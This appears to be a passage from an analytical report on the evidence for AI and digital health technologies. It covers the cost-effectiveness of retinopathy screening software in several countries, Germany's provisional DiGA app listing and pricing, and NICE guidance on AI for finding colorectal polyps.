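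*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Ordinary staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs after four hours' training. For comparison, a reading centre in Wisconsin graded wider images of the same eyes taken by expert photographers. The trial measured diagnostic accuracy and did not follow whether patients kept their sight. Among the 819 patients with usable results from both IDx-DR and the reading centre, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 90%. On these results the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of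 medicine.

A sensitivity of 87% is good or mediocre depending on who would otherwise examine the patient. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye found between 33% and 73% of such cases. Trained graders in Scotland found 91% on average, though they were measured against a different reference standard. A specialist can also notice other diseases. In the trial, IDx-DR gave a negative result to six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. Only patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist lose that check.

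The software may also fail to read a patient's photographs. It gave a result for 96% of patients in the pivotal trial, but for only 67% of 1,716 patients in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, a 2025 study. Patients without a result still need a human to examine them.

Medicare pays each time a clinic uses the software, as it did with computer-aided mammography. The billing code is 92229, and the agency that runs Medicare published proposed payment values for it in 2021. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 economic evaluations. One gives the American payment as $33. Another puts one site's first-year costs at $25,800 for the system, IT integration, support and space. At those prices a clinic would need about 780 examinations to recover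 its costs, before paying the staff who take the photographs. The need for so many examinations probably explains why the second evaluation found better value in larger health systems.

### Where many patients go unexamined

Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial that recruited 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. One group had an IDx-DR examination during the clinic visit. The other got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Because the software is not authorised for people under 22, a retina specialist also checked every photograph.

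All 81 patients in the AI group had an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months. The AI group's rate was 100% in large part because patients had the examination at the visit where they joined the trial. Still, the referral group shows how many patients miss the examination when it requires a second trip.

About as many patients in the trial saw an eye care provider with AI (16 of 81) as without it (18 of 82). The trial's second result is easier to misread, because Wolf and colleagues compare 64% of the patients whom IDx-DR flagged (16 of 25) with 22% of the other group. That 22% is the same 18 patients as a share of the whole group, all of whom were referred for a first examination.

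The difference was in which patients went for an eye exam. Judging by the specialist's check, about ten of the 25 flagged patients had disease and 15 were false alarms. None of the 18 patients in the referral group who went for an exam had disease. If disease was equally common in both groups, about ten patients in the referral group also had it, and it was still undetected six months later. The trial reported no costs or QALYs.

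Studies with weaker designs have found similar rises in uptake at other American clinics. At one paediatric diabetes clinic, examination rates rose from 49% to 95% after it started using autonomous AI, according to the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop*.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* summarises a model that estimates QALYs for low-income patients in American primary care. Over five years, screening with software cost $1,597 per patient and yearly specialist examinations cost $2,083. Patients had 4.942 QALYs with the software and 4.944 with the specialist examinations. The summary presents the resulting ratio, $258,722, as the cost of gaining a QALY, but it is the money saved for each QALY lost. At the American estimate of $104,000 per QALY, the savings from 1,000 patients would buy about 4.7 QALYs elsewhere,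 compared with the 1.9 lost. Five years is too short for much blindness to develop, so the model may miss most of the benefit of finding disease early.

### Where trained graders already read every photograph

England has far fewer unexamined patients. Its programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, with an uptake of 82.7%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. A first grader reads every set of photographs, a second grader checks those that show damage, and a third settles disagreements. Software could replace the first grader, but because most patients are already screened, the gain would have to come from cheaper grading.

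In *An observational study to assess if automated diabetic retinopathy image assessment software*, Tufail, Kapetanakis and colleagues (2016) tested three automated grading products for the NHS's research funder, using photographs of 20,258 consecutive patients at a London hospital. The maker of IDx-DR agreed to take part but withdrew, citing commercial reasons. One product, iGradingM, classed every patient as diseased or unreadable because it could not process photographs centred on the optic disc. England takes these photographs, but Scotland, whose national programme has been using iGradingM for first grading, does not.

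*Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, by Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues, reports the cost results. "Referable" here means disease serious enough to need a specialist, or photographs that nobody could grade.

| | Human graders only | EyeArt as first grader | Retmarker as first grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading cost per patient | $39 | $34 | $31 |
| Referable cases flagged, of 2,844 | Reference standard | 2,668 (94%) | 2,416 (85%) |
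| Patients with no retinopathy flagged | Reference standard | 80% | 47% |

The published ratios are savings of $7.14 (EyeArt) and $18.69 (Retmarker) per "appropriate outcome" missed. These ratios are of little use to an assessor because the measure counts each false alarm as a failure, although a human grader would later correct it. The missed cases matter more. EyeArt saved about $102,000 and missed 176 referable cases, 98 of which were unreadable photographs. At the York estimate of £13,000 per QALY, that money would buy about five QALYs. Replacing the first grader with EyeArt would therefore do net harm only if patients lost more than about ten days of full health per missed case on average, or about seven days for Retmarker.

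Both figures assume that human graders miss nothing. If graders miss about 9% of referable cases, as in Scotland, EyeArt's saving comes with no extra missed cases, while Retmarker misses more than the graders do. The saving may not free up cash, but graders are hard to recruit and the number of people with diabetes is rising, so the programme could use the time saved to avoid hiring.

Two Scottish evaluations, from 2007 and 2010, put automated grading at under $0.20 a patient and manual grading at $1.91, and both favoured the software. In a later study by Prescott and colleagues, of software for detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, the verdict depended on the comparator. The study found the software better than England's manual method but worse than Scotland's. In Leigh and colleagues' summary, the automated method cost $147 a patient per year, compared with $153 for England's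 manual method and $140 for Scotland's.

Some newer software does better. AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reports that researchers invited 25 companies to test their products on 1.2 million images from North East London, and eight accepted. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, published an outside review of the evidence, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (UK NSC, 2026). The review found that three of the eight products, including a newer version of EyeArt, were as sensitive as human graders for referable disease, but Retmarker was not. All three flagged more healthy patients than human graders did, and nobody knows how the people who do the second grading would respond to the extra work.

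The London researchers concluded in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) that such software could be cost-effective. The committee's reviewers found no British economic evaluation published since 2020 and no study of whether patients kept more of their sight. They judged that some products met the accuracy criterion, but that the evidence did not meet the criteria for clinical and cost-effectiveness. They proposed testing the best products inside the NHS programme while recording referrals, workload and costs, which is close to a research-only recommendation. In May the UK NSC still did not recommend automated grading, and it consulted on the review until 3 August (UK NSC, 2026).

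### Singapore's mixed system

Singapore's national programme had 390,006 patients enrolled in 2015. Xie and colleagues compared the cost of three ways of grading their eye photographs. Human graders cost $77 per patient per year, and software trained on 76,370 Singaporean images cost $66. Using the software first and sending only its positive results to a human grader cost $62.

Keeping some human graders is cheaper than having none because they reduce false alarms. Leigh and colleagues list the same sensitivity, 89.9%, for all three methods, but specificity was 81.8% for the software alone and 99.6% with a human check. Of every 1,000 people without referable disease, the software alone would send 182 to a specialist and the mixed system about four. A specialist's time costs much more than a grader's second look. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* reports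 that the software's specificity affected the cost difference more than any other variable.

*Telemedicine and delivery of ophthalmic care in rural and remote communities* reports that a mixed system, in which human graders check the software's readings, would save Singapore $15 a patient. That comes to $15 million a year by 2050, when the country expects to have a million people with diabetes. The study behind this estimate assumed equal health effects and compared only costs, so it gives no incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER). It also left out treatment and long-term outcomes, and some of the researchers had patent interests in the software. The result depends on having graders, and a remote clinic may not have them.

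### One country, two verdicts

Studies from China show that the comparator changes the result even within one country. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* cites a model of rural patients in which AI screening cost $15,595 per QALY compared with no screening, about half the model's threshold of $30,224. In a second rural model, in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, the figure was $1,108. In a third model, set in Shanghai, where retinal experts could read the photographs remotely, AI was not cost-effective.

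| Setting | What the software replaces | Change in cost per patient | Health effect | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural China | No screening | +$5,211 | +0.33 QALYs | $15,595 |
| US low-income clinics | Yearly specialist examination | −$486 over five years | −0.002 QALYs | $258,722 saved per QALY lost |
| London | First human grader | −$5 to −$8 per screening | Not estimated in QALYs | Not published |
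| Singapore | Some or all human grading | −$15 or −$11 a year | Assumed equal | Not applicable |
| Shanghai | Remote reading by experts | −$0.50 per screening | Fewer cases found | Not cost-effective |

The Shanghai model assumed that the experts never made a mistake and that the software missed about 20% of cases, which biases the result in the experts' favour. Even so, a saving of 50 cents can offset very little missed disease. Where the alternative is no screening, the same software would still find about 80% of cases.

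### Patients who never reach a specialist

Detecting retinopathy protects sight only if the patient then gets treatment, and many referred patients never attend follow-up appointments. Wolf and colleagues report that only 5% to 30% attended after earlier American programmes where specialists read the photographs remotely. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US cohort in which 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) attended within three months when clinics used IDx-DR, compared with 14 of 117 (12%) without it. That study did not randomise patients.

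*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomised 275 patients whose photographs the software had flagged to hear the result at once or wait for a human grader. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their referral appointment, against 39.6% of those who waited. The difference only just reached statistical significance. It probably arose because staff could explain the result and arrange the referral while the patient was still in the clinic.

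Attendance at specialist appointments can matter more than the software's accuracy. Of 100 patients with referable disease, IDx-DR would flag about 87, and 31 of them would see a specialist at the American cohort's attendance rate. Raising the software's sensitivity to 97% would lead three or four more patients to see a specialist, while raising attendance to the 64% in ACCESS would lead 25 more to do so.

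Attendance after referral can also change an economic verdict. Both rural Chinese models assumed that every referred patient attended, while another Chinese study assumed 19% in rural areas. If QALY gains fell in proportion and costs stayed the same, the cost per QALY would rise from $15,595 to about $82,000 in one model, far over the threshold, and from $1,108 to about $5,800 in the other. Treatment costs would also fall, so both higher figures are upper limits. Most of the 18 evaluations that Leigh and colleagues reviewed assumed equal attendance with and without AI, or left attendance out, and so may instead undervalue software that gives an immediate result. The use proposed for England would not bring that benefit, because patients whom the software flagged would still wait for a human grader.

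## Germany's provisional listing of digital health applications

Since 2020, Germany's statutory insurers, which cover most of the population, have had to pay for any health app on an official list, and the regulator can list an app before its maker has shown that it works. The UK NSC's reviewers, by contrast, wanted the best eye-scan software tested inside the NHS programme before any national decision.

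The apps are known as DiGA, short for *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, counts 58 on the list at the end of 2025. More than half are for mental illness, and the rest are for conditions such as back pain, tinnitus and obesity. There seems to be no published count of how many use AI, so little of the evidence below is specifically about AI, but it shows what can happen when insurers pay for software before its benefits are proven.

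### How an app gets onto the list

A DiGA is a medical device in the form of an app or website that helps patients detect, monitor, treat or relieve an illness, injury or disability. Doctors and psychotherapists prescribe most of them. Patients with the right diagnosis can also ask their insurer directly, and patients got 13% of the apps used in 2025 this way. The insurer issues a code, and the maker can bill once the patient enters it. One code usually covers 90 days.

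The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months to review an application. It checks data protection, technical quality, ease of use and whether the app has a "positive care effect". The law accepts either a medical benefit or an improvement in the organisation of care that matters to patients, as quoted by the app makers' association in its comments on a draft bill (SVDGV, 2026). BfArM does not ask what the app costs or how many QALYs it gains.

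To prove the effect, the maker has to show that patients do better with the app than without it. The result can depend on what care the comparison patients receive, since an app that does better than a waiting list may add little for someone who already sees a therapist. The insurers' billing data don't show whether patients use an app during psychotherapy or while waiting for it.

Permanent listing requires proof of benefit, but a maker without it can apply for provisional listing if its app is in a lower risk class. The maker then has 12 months to finish a study, which can be extended to 24. If the study fails, the regulator is supposed to remove the app.

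### Who pays what, and when

For the first 12 months, the maker sets the price alone, whether or not it has proof. Prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. A price negotiated with the insurers' association applies from the thirteenth month, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides can't agree.

However, the association cannot negotiate until the trial period ends, which takes 20 months on average. Insurers keep paying the maker's price in the meantime, and the maker must later refund the difference. If the app fails, the price from month 13 usually becomes zero, so the maker must repay everything it received from then on. The maker always keeps the money it received for the first 12 months.

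The table applies this to an invented app with a 24-month trial period and 1,000 uses in each of two years. Its price is €544 per use, the average set by makers, and would later fall to €227, the average negotiated price.

| | App proves its effect | App fails, maker repays | App fails, maker is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay in year 1 | €544,000 | €544,000 | €544,000 |
| Insurers pay in year 2 | €544,000 | €544,000 | €544,000 |
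| Maker refunds | €317,000 | €544,000 | €0 |
| Final cost to insurers | €771,000 | €544,000 | €1,088,000 |

sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, is a real example of the case in the last column. The regulator provisionally listed it in October 2022 and removed it two years later for lack of proof. The maker sued, and a court put the app back on the list with an emergency order. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and the app came off the list in January 2026 after a higher court's ruling. Insurers had paid €690 per use for more than three years, and they expect to lose most of the refunds, which could exceed €10 million.

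Price caps on the apps are loose. They apply only to apps with more than 2,000 uses in their first year, and apps whose main function relies on AI are exempt. The associations calculate the caps from makers' prices alone. The cap for mental illness is currently €599 for 90 days, more than twice the average negotiated price.

### The record after five years

By the end of 2025 the regulator had listed 74 apps, 60 of them provisionally.

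| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps | Average maker's price | Average negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | €564 | €228 |
| Provisional, later permanent | 34 | €539 | €227 |
| Still provisional | 10 | €603 | None yet |
| Removed | 16 | €500 | Usually €0 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their trial period, 34 (68%) gained a permanent listing, although one in five of those kept only part of its original scope. Makers charged about the same for apps that had evidence when first listed as for apps that had none.

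Negotiation cut app prices by 59% on average. The largest cut, 88% for an app called levidex, overstates the change, because the old price was for a one-off licence and the new one covers 90 days. Negotiated prices range only from €185 to €260, for conditions as different as tinnitus, depression and endometriosis. The apps are unlikely to all do about the same amount of good, so the parties have probably settled on a going rate.

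That rate could still be reasonable. If one more QALY costs German insurers about €41,000, the older of the two Dutch estimates, an app would have to give the average user about two extra days of full health to be worth €227, or nearly five to be worth €544. Two days is equivalent to an improvement of about 0.02 in quality of life over the 90 days of use. A modestly effective app could achieve that, but paying any price for an ineffective one takes money from other care.

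Insurers have spent €401 million on the apps. They spent €171 million of that in 2025, 62% more than in 2024. Most of the growth came from Oviva Direkt, an app for obesity, which accounted for 44% of all uses in 2025 and €68 million of the cost. The insurers' association blames marketing for the growth. Makers may advertise the apps to the public, which German law forbids for prescription medicines, and some arrange a short questionnaire and a video call with a doctor who has never met the patient. The association also suspects that many users don't have the condition the app is for, but it can't check because prescriptions for apps don't state a diagnosis.

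### How good the trials are

Karl Broich, the regulator's president, writes in *DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann, 2026), published by the makers' association, that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised controlled trials. That is much better evidence than exists for most radiology software on sale in Europe. But Broich also cites a 2025 systematic review of 23 published studies on 21 apps, which found that the studies varied widely in design, outcomes and length, and advised readers to check the reported effects for bias.

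Bias is a particular worry here because patients know whether they have the app. In depression or chronic pain the main outcome is usually a questionnaire the patient fills in, and someone who hoped for the app and was put on a waiting list may report feeling worse for that reason alone.

Data from routine use can't settle whether the apps work. Broich mentions a registry of rheumatology patients in which 51% of app users reported an improvement, but a registry of users can't show how many would have improved without the app. In the insurers' data, 18% of the codes issued were never used, and 83% of users did not renew after the first period. Presumably some of those who stopped had got better and others had given up.

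### Rule changes since 2024

The Digital Act of 2024 opened the list to devices in risk class IIb, which in EU law includes software whose errors could cause a serious deterioration in a patient's health. Makers of these devices need proof before listing and cannot use the provisional route. AI software that diagnoses serious illness would often fall into this class or a higher one.

Since January 2026, the same reforms have required new price agreements to tie part of the price to results. SVDGV's *Positionspapier zum Gesetzgebungsverfahren GKV-Beitragssatzstabilisierungsgesetz*, a position paper on a later savings law, puts the minimum share at 20%. An ordinance in force since February 2026 requires makers to report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The first reports are not due until April 2027, more than a year after the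 payment rule began.

Insurers and makers oppose the change and wrote jointly to the health minister in November 2025 (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V*). They regard it as bureaucracy that will produce no new knowledge. They are right that it can't measure benefit, because the reports have no comparison group and many patients with back pain or depression improve without treatment. The reports could still be useful for AI products, since a sudden fall in users' results after a software update would be a warning.

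A savings law of July 2026 instead tied price cuts to volume. From January 2027, the negotiated price must fall by at least 2% for apps with more than 3,000 uses a year and by at least 30% for those with more than 100,000 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Only Oviva Direkt exceeded the higher threshold in 2025. Thirty per cent of insurers' spending on it that year was about €20 million. The law did not change provisional listing.

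A May 2026 draft bill would extend the scheme to remote monitoring, the kind of service that England tested in the Whole System Demonstrator. SVDGV wants the regulator to judge the software and the staff who respond to it as one package. Judging them together is the right way to measure the effect, but the cost of the staff would then have to count too, and current price negotiations cover only the app.

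### The makers' reply

Meskendahl and Bachmann present the same figures as a success. Nearly 70% of provisional apps that finished their trial period became permanent, which they take as proof of the trial year's importance. SVDGV (2025) had already asked the insurers to delete the evidence chapter from their previous report, arguing that judging evidence is the regulator's job and that the insurers had not examined the studies. This is a fair point about the studies, but the insurers' complaint about prices doesn't depend on it.

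Later figures have strengthened the insurers' case in the dispute over unpaid refunds. BVMed, the medical technology companies' association, responded to the same report by saying it knew of only three insolvencies, and asked for the number and size of the unpaid claims. The insurers now report nine insolvent makers and more than €25 million at risk on apps that the regulator has removed. BVMed has since called their conclusion about excessive prices one-sided, and wants the discussion to include opaque or very demanding requirements on makers.

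SVDGV argues in its position paper that apps are not cheap to run once written, because hosting, support, security certification and updates cost more as the number of users grows. Most makers have kept selling at around €227, so that price probably covers the cost of serving one more patient. But the insolvencies suggest that it doesn't always cover development and trials as well.

The makers have offered a concession on first-year prices. The position paper proposes a fixed price during the trial period, equal to the average negotiated price of comparable apps, for applications made after May 2028. SVDGV estimates that its proposal would save about €15 million a year. The paper adds that a fixed price would end disputes over refunds. It would for apps that succeed, but the maker of a failed app would still have to refund the second year's money unless the rules changed to let it keep that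 too.

### France's one-year version

France introduced its own early-payment scheme, PECAN (*prise en charge anticipée numérique*), in 2023. It covers digital treatments and remote monitoring that look promising but lack final proof. In *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment*, Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues (2026) group it with DiGA as a way for payers to support early decisions while evidence is still coming in. They argue that makers often lack the money or the incentive to produce that evidence. PECAN leaves less to the maker than DiGA does. It pays for one non-renewable year and the state sets the tariff, so a French maker can't charge four times the eventual price or stay on the scheme for three years.

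### Who bears the cost of an app that does not work

In the first year, the people who pay insurance contributions bear the cost of failed apps. Insurers paid €7.5 million for the 16 removed apps in their first year on the list, about 9% of all first-year spending on DiGA. After that, makers are supposed to bear the cost by refunding insurers, but more than €25 million of those refunds may never arrive. If none of that money is repaid, failed apps will have cost about €33 million, or 8% of everything insurers have spent on the scheme. These figures leave out doctors' fees and the time patients spent on an app when another treatment might have helped them.

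Apps that stayed on the list have cost contributors more than apps that were removed. The insurers calculate that they paid €56 million above the average negotiated price during apps' first years, and at least €48 million of that went to apps still listed at the end of 2025. The €56 million averages about €750,000 for each of the 74 apps, which might have paid for a good part of an independent trial. But the subsidy depended on sales, so the makers that marketed best received the most, whatever they spent on research.

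The trial period has worked better than the pricing. Medicare paid for computer-aided mammography for about fifteen years without setting a deadline for showing a benefit. Germany set one, as NICE does in a conditional recommendation, and the regulator removed 16 apps that missed it or failed to show a benefit. Because insurers pay per use, spending on an app stopped when it left the list, and there was no ten-year contract to cancel.

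The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and have negotiated prices apply from the first day. Changing the pricing alone would achieve most of the benefit. At a negotiated price of €227 per use, the removed apps would have cost roughly €3.4 million in their first year instead of €7.5 million, and insurers would no longer pay a large premium on successful apps. Insurers could also withhold payments from month 13 until the study is finished, which would protect them if a maker became insolvent, although small makers would find it harder to survive the wait. Without provisional listing, patients would have waited an average of 20 months longer for the 34 apps that later proved beneficial.

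Even €227 is generous for an app not yet shown to work. If €227 is a fair price for an app that works, and about two-thirds of provisional apps turn out to work, a fair price during the trial period is about €154. Makers of AI apps can currently set any price in the first year. App makers have proposed a fixed trial price that would still exempt AI apps in the first year, as an incentive for innovation.

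## NICE decisions on AI for colonoscopy and for heart scans

NICE can allow the NHS to use AI products before the evidence for them is complete, but its HealthTech guidance does not require hospitals to buy them. German insurers, by contrast, must pay for a provisionally listed app while its maker gathers proof that it works. In 2026 NICE issued HealthTech guidance on software that helps doctors find growths in the bowel and on CaRi-Heart, software that predicts deaths from heart disease. Dozens of randomised trials had tested the bowel software, and NICE allowed the use of six products for four years while their makers collect more evidence. The published case for CaRi-Heart relied mainly on studies showing that it predicts deaths, and NICE recommended it for everyone who has the relevant scan after chest pain.

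### Early, routine and existing use

The HealthTech programme has three routes. In a routine-use assessment, such as the one for CaRi-Heart, the committee decides whether a product is ready for widespread use. An existing-use assessment compares products of a kind the NHS already buys. An early-use assessment, formerly called early value assessment, is for promising products with little evidence.

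Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of the programme's manual, analysts can work with less evidence and analysis than they would normally need. They may search the literature quickly, use studies of other patients or settings, and rely on surrogate outcomes where nobody has measured the final ones. They discuss the likely biases in the main studies but don't have to appraise every study in full. If they can't build a complete economic model, they can adapt an existing one or work out how well the product would have to perform to be worth its cost.

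The committee then decides whether the product has "plausible potential" to meet an unmet need and offer value for money. It also considers whether hospitals can manage the risks of early use, for example by negotiating a different payment arrangement. If adoption brings large costs that can't be recovered, the committee needs greater confidence that the product will be cost-effective.

Hospitals can use core NHS funding to buy a product that the NICE committee conditionally recommends. If the committee recommends a product only for research, the money has to come from the company, a research grant or another source outside core NHS funding. The committee can also reject a product.

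When NICE conditionally recommends a product through the early route, the remaining questions should normally be ones that studies can answer within three years. At the end of that period, the company submits its results, and NICE can re-evaluate the product and decide whether hospitals should adopt it routinely. If the company never collects the evidence, NICE can withdraw the guidance.

### The National HealthTech Access Programme

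The National HealthTech Access Programme will make funding compulsory for a few products. NICE describes it as an expansion of technology appraisals, so the funding duty and the higher threshold range should apply.

One of the first two topics is a sponge on a string that patients swallow to collect cells, which a laboratory then checks for signs of oesophageal cancer. The other, the programme's first AI topic, is software that reads images of prostate and breast tissue, marks suspicious regions and grades tumours for the pathologist. NICE expects it to speed up reports and free pathologists' time. A funding duty means every hospital will pay the licence fee, but the value of the freed time will depend on how each hospital uses it.

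Ministers have also referred to NICE AI that helps analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, subject to further evidence. In a large British trial, using AI to reorder the X-ray queue did not speed up diagnosis, which is a good reason for that caution.

AI that helps radiologists read prostate MRI scans is a separate topic in the ordinary HealthTech programme. NICE consulted on draft guidance from 11 August to 1 September 2026 and scheduled the final version for 12 November. NICE identifies slow reading and uneven accuracy between radiologists as the problems to solve. The most useful evidence would show how many unnecessary biopsies the software prevents and how many cancers needing treatment it finds.

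### What the early route has produced

In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE count 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations between 2010 and 2026. Twenty-eight of the evaluations (85%) used the early route. Of the 27 that NICE had finished, 23 allowed conditional or routine use of at least one product.

The share of products restricted to research must be higher than four in 27, because a whole topic counts as a success if even one product is accepted. In the colonoscopy guidance, for example, NICE limited four of the ten products to research for every use. The most common essential gap in the evidence, found in 15 evaluations, was in effectiveness, where either nobody had compared the product with standard care or the studies were too short.

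In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) criticise the early route. They belong to a University of Exeter group that carries out these assessments for NICE. By May 2025, 19 of 21 early assessments had led to a conditional recommendation, and no product had finished collecting its evidence. The group expected the first reassessments in 2026.

An early assessment takes about six months, of which the analysts get only nine weeks. Of the nine early assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, only four included a new or adapted decision model. In an assessment of digital therapies for depression, the Exeter group could estimate cost-effectiveness for only three of seven products.

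A more serious problem is that an early decision may be expensive to reverse. Hospitals pay to train staff, connect the software to their systems and reorganise care, and are unlikely to recover that money if NICE later rejects the software. Removing it may cost more still. Under NICE's manual, committees should take irrecoverable costs into account, but Lovell and colleagues point out that analysts have no guidance on how to measure them.

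The quality of the new evidence is also in doubt. NICE sets no agreed standard for the data, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty except a greater risk of rejection at the end. Non-compliance has been widespread in similar agreements for medicines, which have often left the main uncertainties unresolved. Funding for the studies is short too, with one public round supporting seven projects and no other round confirmed by 2025.

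Lovell and colleagues conclude that early adoption moves risk from the innovator to NHS patients. In return, patients benefit years sooner from the products that succeed. They suggest weighing this risk against the earlier benefit with a value-of-information analysis that includes the cost of reversing the decision, but NICE does not require this analysis.

The group adds that the early route suits clear cases but can't give reliable estimates for borderline ones. But companies have a strong incentive to charge the most that a buyer will accept, and a product priced that way is always borderline.

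### Six products that help find polyps

Most bowel cancers start as polyps, small growths on the bowel's lining. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and can remove any polyps it shows. Detection software highlights areas of the live video that might be polyps, and the endoscopist decides what to do about them. Some products also help the endoscopist characterise a polyp, which means judging whether it could become cancerous.

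Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* (2025) describes the draft guidance, which allowed five products. NICE's final guidance of 19 March, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), added a sixth, CADDIE. The draft had left it out because the committee had no price for it. CADDIE's maker supplied the costs during the consultation, and the model then gave much the same result for CADDIE as for the other products.

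| Use | Conditional recommendation | Research only |
|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in most patients | CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius, MAGENTIQ-COLO | Argus, Discovery, EMIS, ENDOANGEL |
| Characterising polyps in most patients | None | CADDIE, CAD EYE, GI Genius, MAGENTIQ-COLO |
| Either use in patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome | None | All ten products |

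Most trials excluded people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. They also excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease, whose bowels can look different.

The analysts reviewed 70 studies, most of them randomised trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. AI raised the rate in every study, and the pooled increase was statistically significant for seven of the ten products. In NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments*, Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, cites pooled trials with 9,639 patients in which the software raised the rate by 12%, with a plausible range of 3% to 22%. With a 12% increase, endoscopists who find an adenoma in 40% of patients unaided would find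 one in about 45% with GI Genius.

The extra polyps found with the software were mostly small. For advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk, the results favoured AI, but chance could explain the difference for every product. The same was true of sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous and are harder to spot.

### Do more polyps found mean fewer cancers?

The adenoma detection rate is a surrogate outcome, and the main dispute was whether it still predicts cancer when software raises it. Medtronic relied on a 2014 study by Corley and colleagues of 314,872 colonoscopies, in which each extra percentage point in an endoscopist's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient later developed bowel cancer. In a second study, patients of endoscopists who improved their rate over time had 37% fewer cancers.

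The Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which accredits endoscopy services, argued that this link may not hold for AI. Endoscopists with high detection rates tend to inspect the whole bowel carefully. They find more small polyps, and they also see cancers and large polyps that a hasty colleague's camera never shows. Software can't highlight a polyp that the camera hasn't shown, so it could raise the detection rate without the benefits of careful inspection.

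The two views give very different estimates of how many cancers AI would prevent. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 patients would develop bowel cancer in the years after an ordinary colonoscopy. By Corley's relationship, raising the detection rate from 40% to 44.8% would cut that risk by about 14%, or 0.4 cancers per 1,000 patients. But an expert told NICE's committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. If the 48 extra patients with an adenoma each had one small polyp, removing those polyps would prevent fewer than 0.05 cancers, about an eighth as many. The figure would be higher if AI also found more of the larger adenomas, but it is unclear from the trials whether it does.

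Laboratories may also have to examine the polyps, and some patients will have enough of them to qualify for repeat colonoscopies under existing guidelines. NHS colonoscopy services already struggle to meet demand, so unnecessary repeat examinations could delay diagnosis for people with symptoms. The software adds only one or two minutes to the procedure, though some endoscopists told NICE they found it distracting. Few studies reported false alarms, and the committee expected endoscopists to dismiss them.

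### What happens when the software is switched off

Endoscopists who get used to AI pointing out polyps may become worse at finding them without it. NAIAD, a large study in NHS hospitals, measured detection before the hospitals began using one of the products and again after it was withdrawn. The NICE committee concluded that it couldn't distinguish loss of skill from other changes, such as a different mix of patients. Clinical experts also told the committee about studies abroad in which detection fell below its original level after the AI was removed. Those comparisons have the same weakness, and the studies weren't designed to measure loss of skill.

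Even so, a possible loss of skill matters for a four-year permission. If unaided detection does fall, a hospital that gives up the software in 2030 will offer patients worse colonoscopies than it did in 2026, at least until its staff regain their skill. The committee's model did not include this irrecoverable loss of health. Later trials would also be distorted, because a study that started after several years of routine use would compare AI with endoscopists whose unaided skill had declined, making the software look better than it is.

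### Why the cost models can disagree

The analysts modelled an imaginary group of patients having one colonoscopy. They started with published estimates of how many adenomas endoscopists miss, and used the increase in the detection rate in the trials to estimate how many fewer would be missed with AI. They then assigned each missed adenoma or cancer a lifetime cost and a loss of QALYs, both taken from an existing model of bowel cancer.

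Every product that the analysts could model came out as cost-effective, and all but one saved money and improved health. But the differences in cost and health were so small that each product had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

Several modelling choices could bias the result in either direction. For some products, the analysts had no separate results for advanced adenomas, so they applied the overall increase to all adenomas, which probably exaggerates the benefit. They also left out the extra surveillance that small polyps would trigger, which favours AI. The model assumed that all later colonoscopies would be done without AI, which omits some future benefit and future licence fees, but the analysts expected this to have a small effect.

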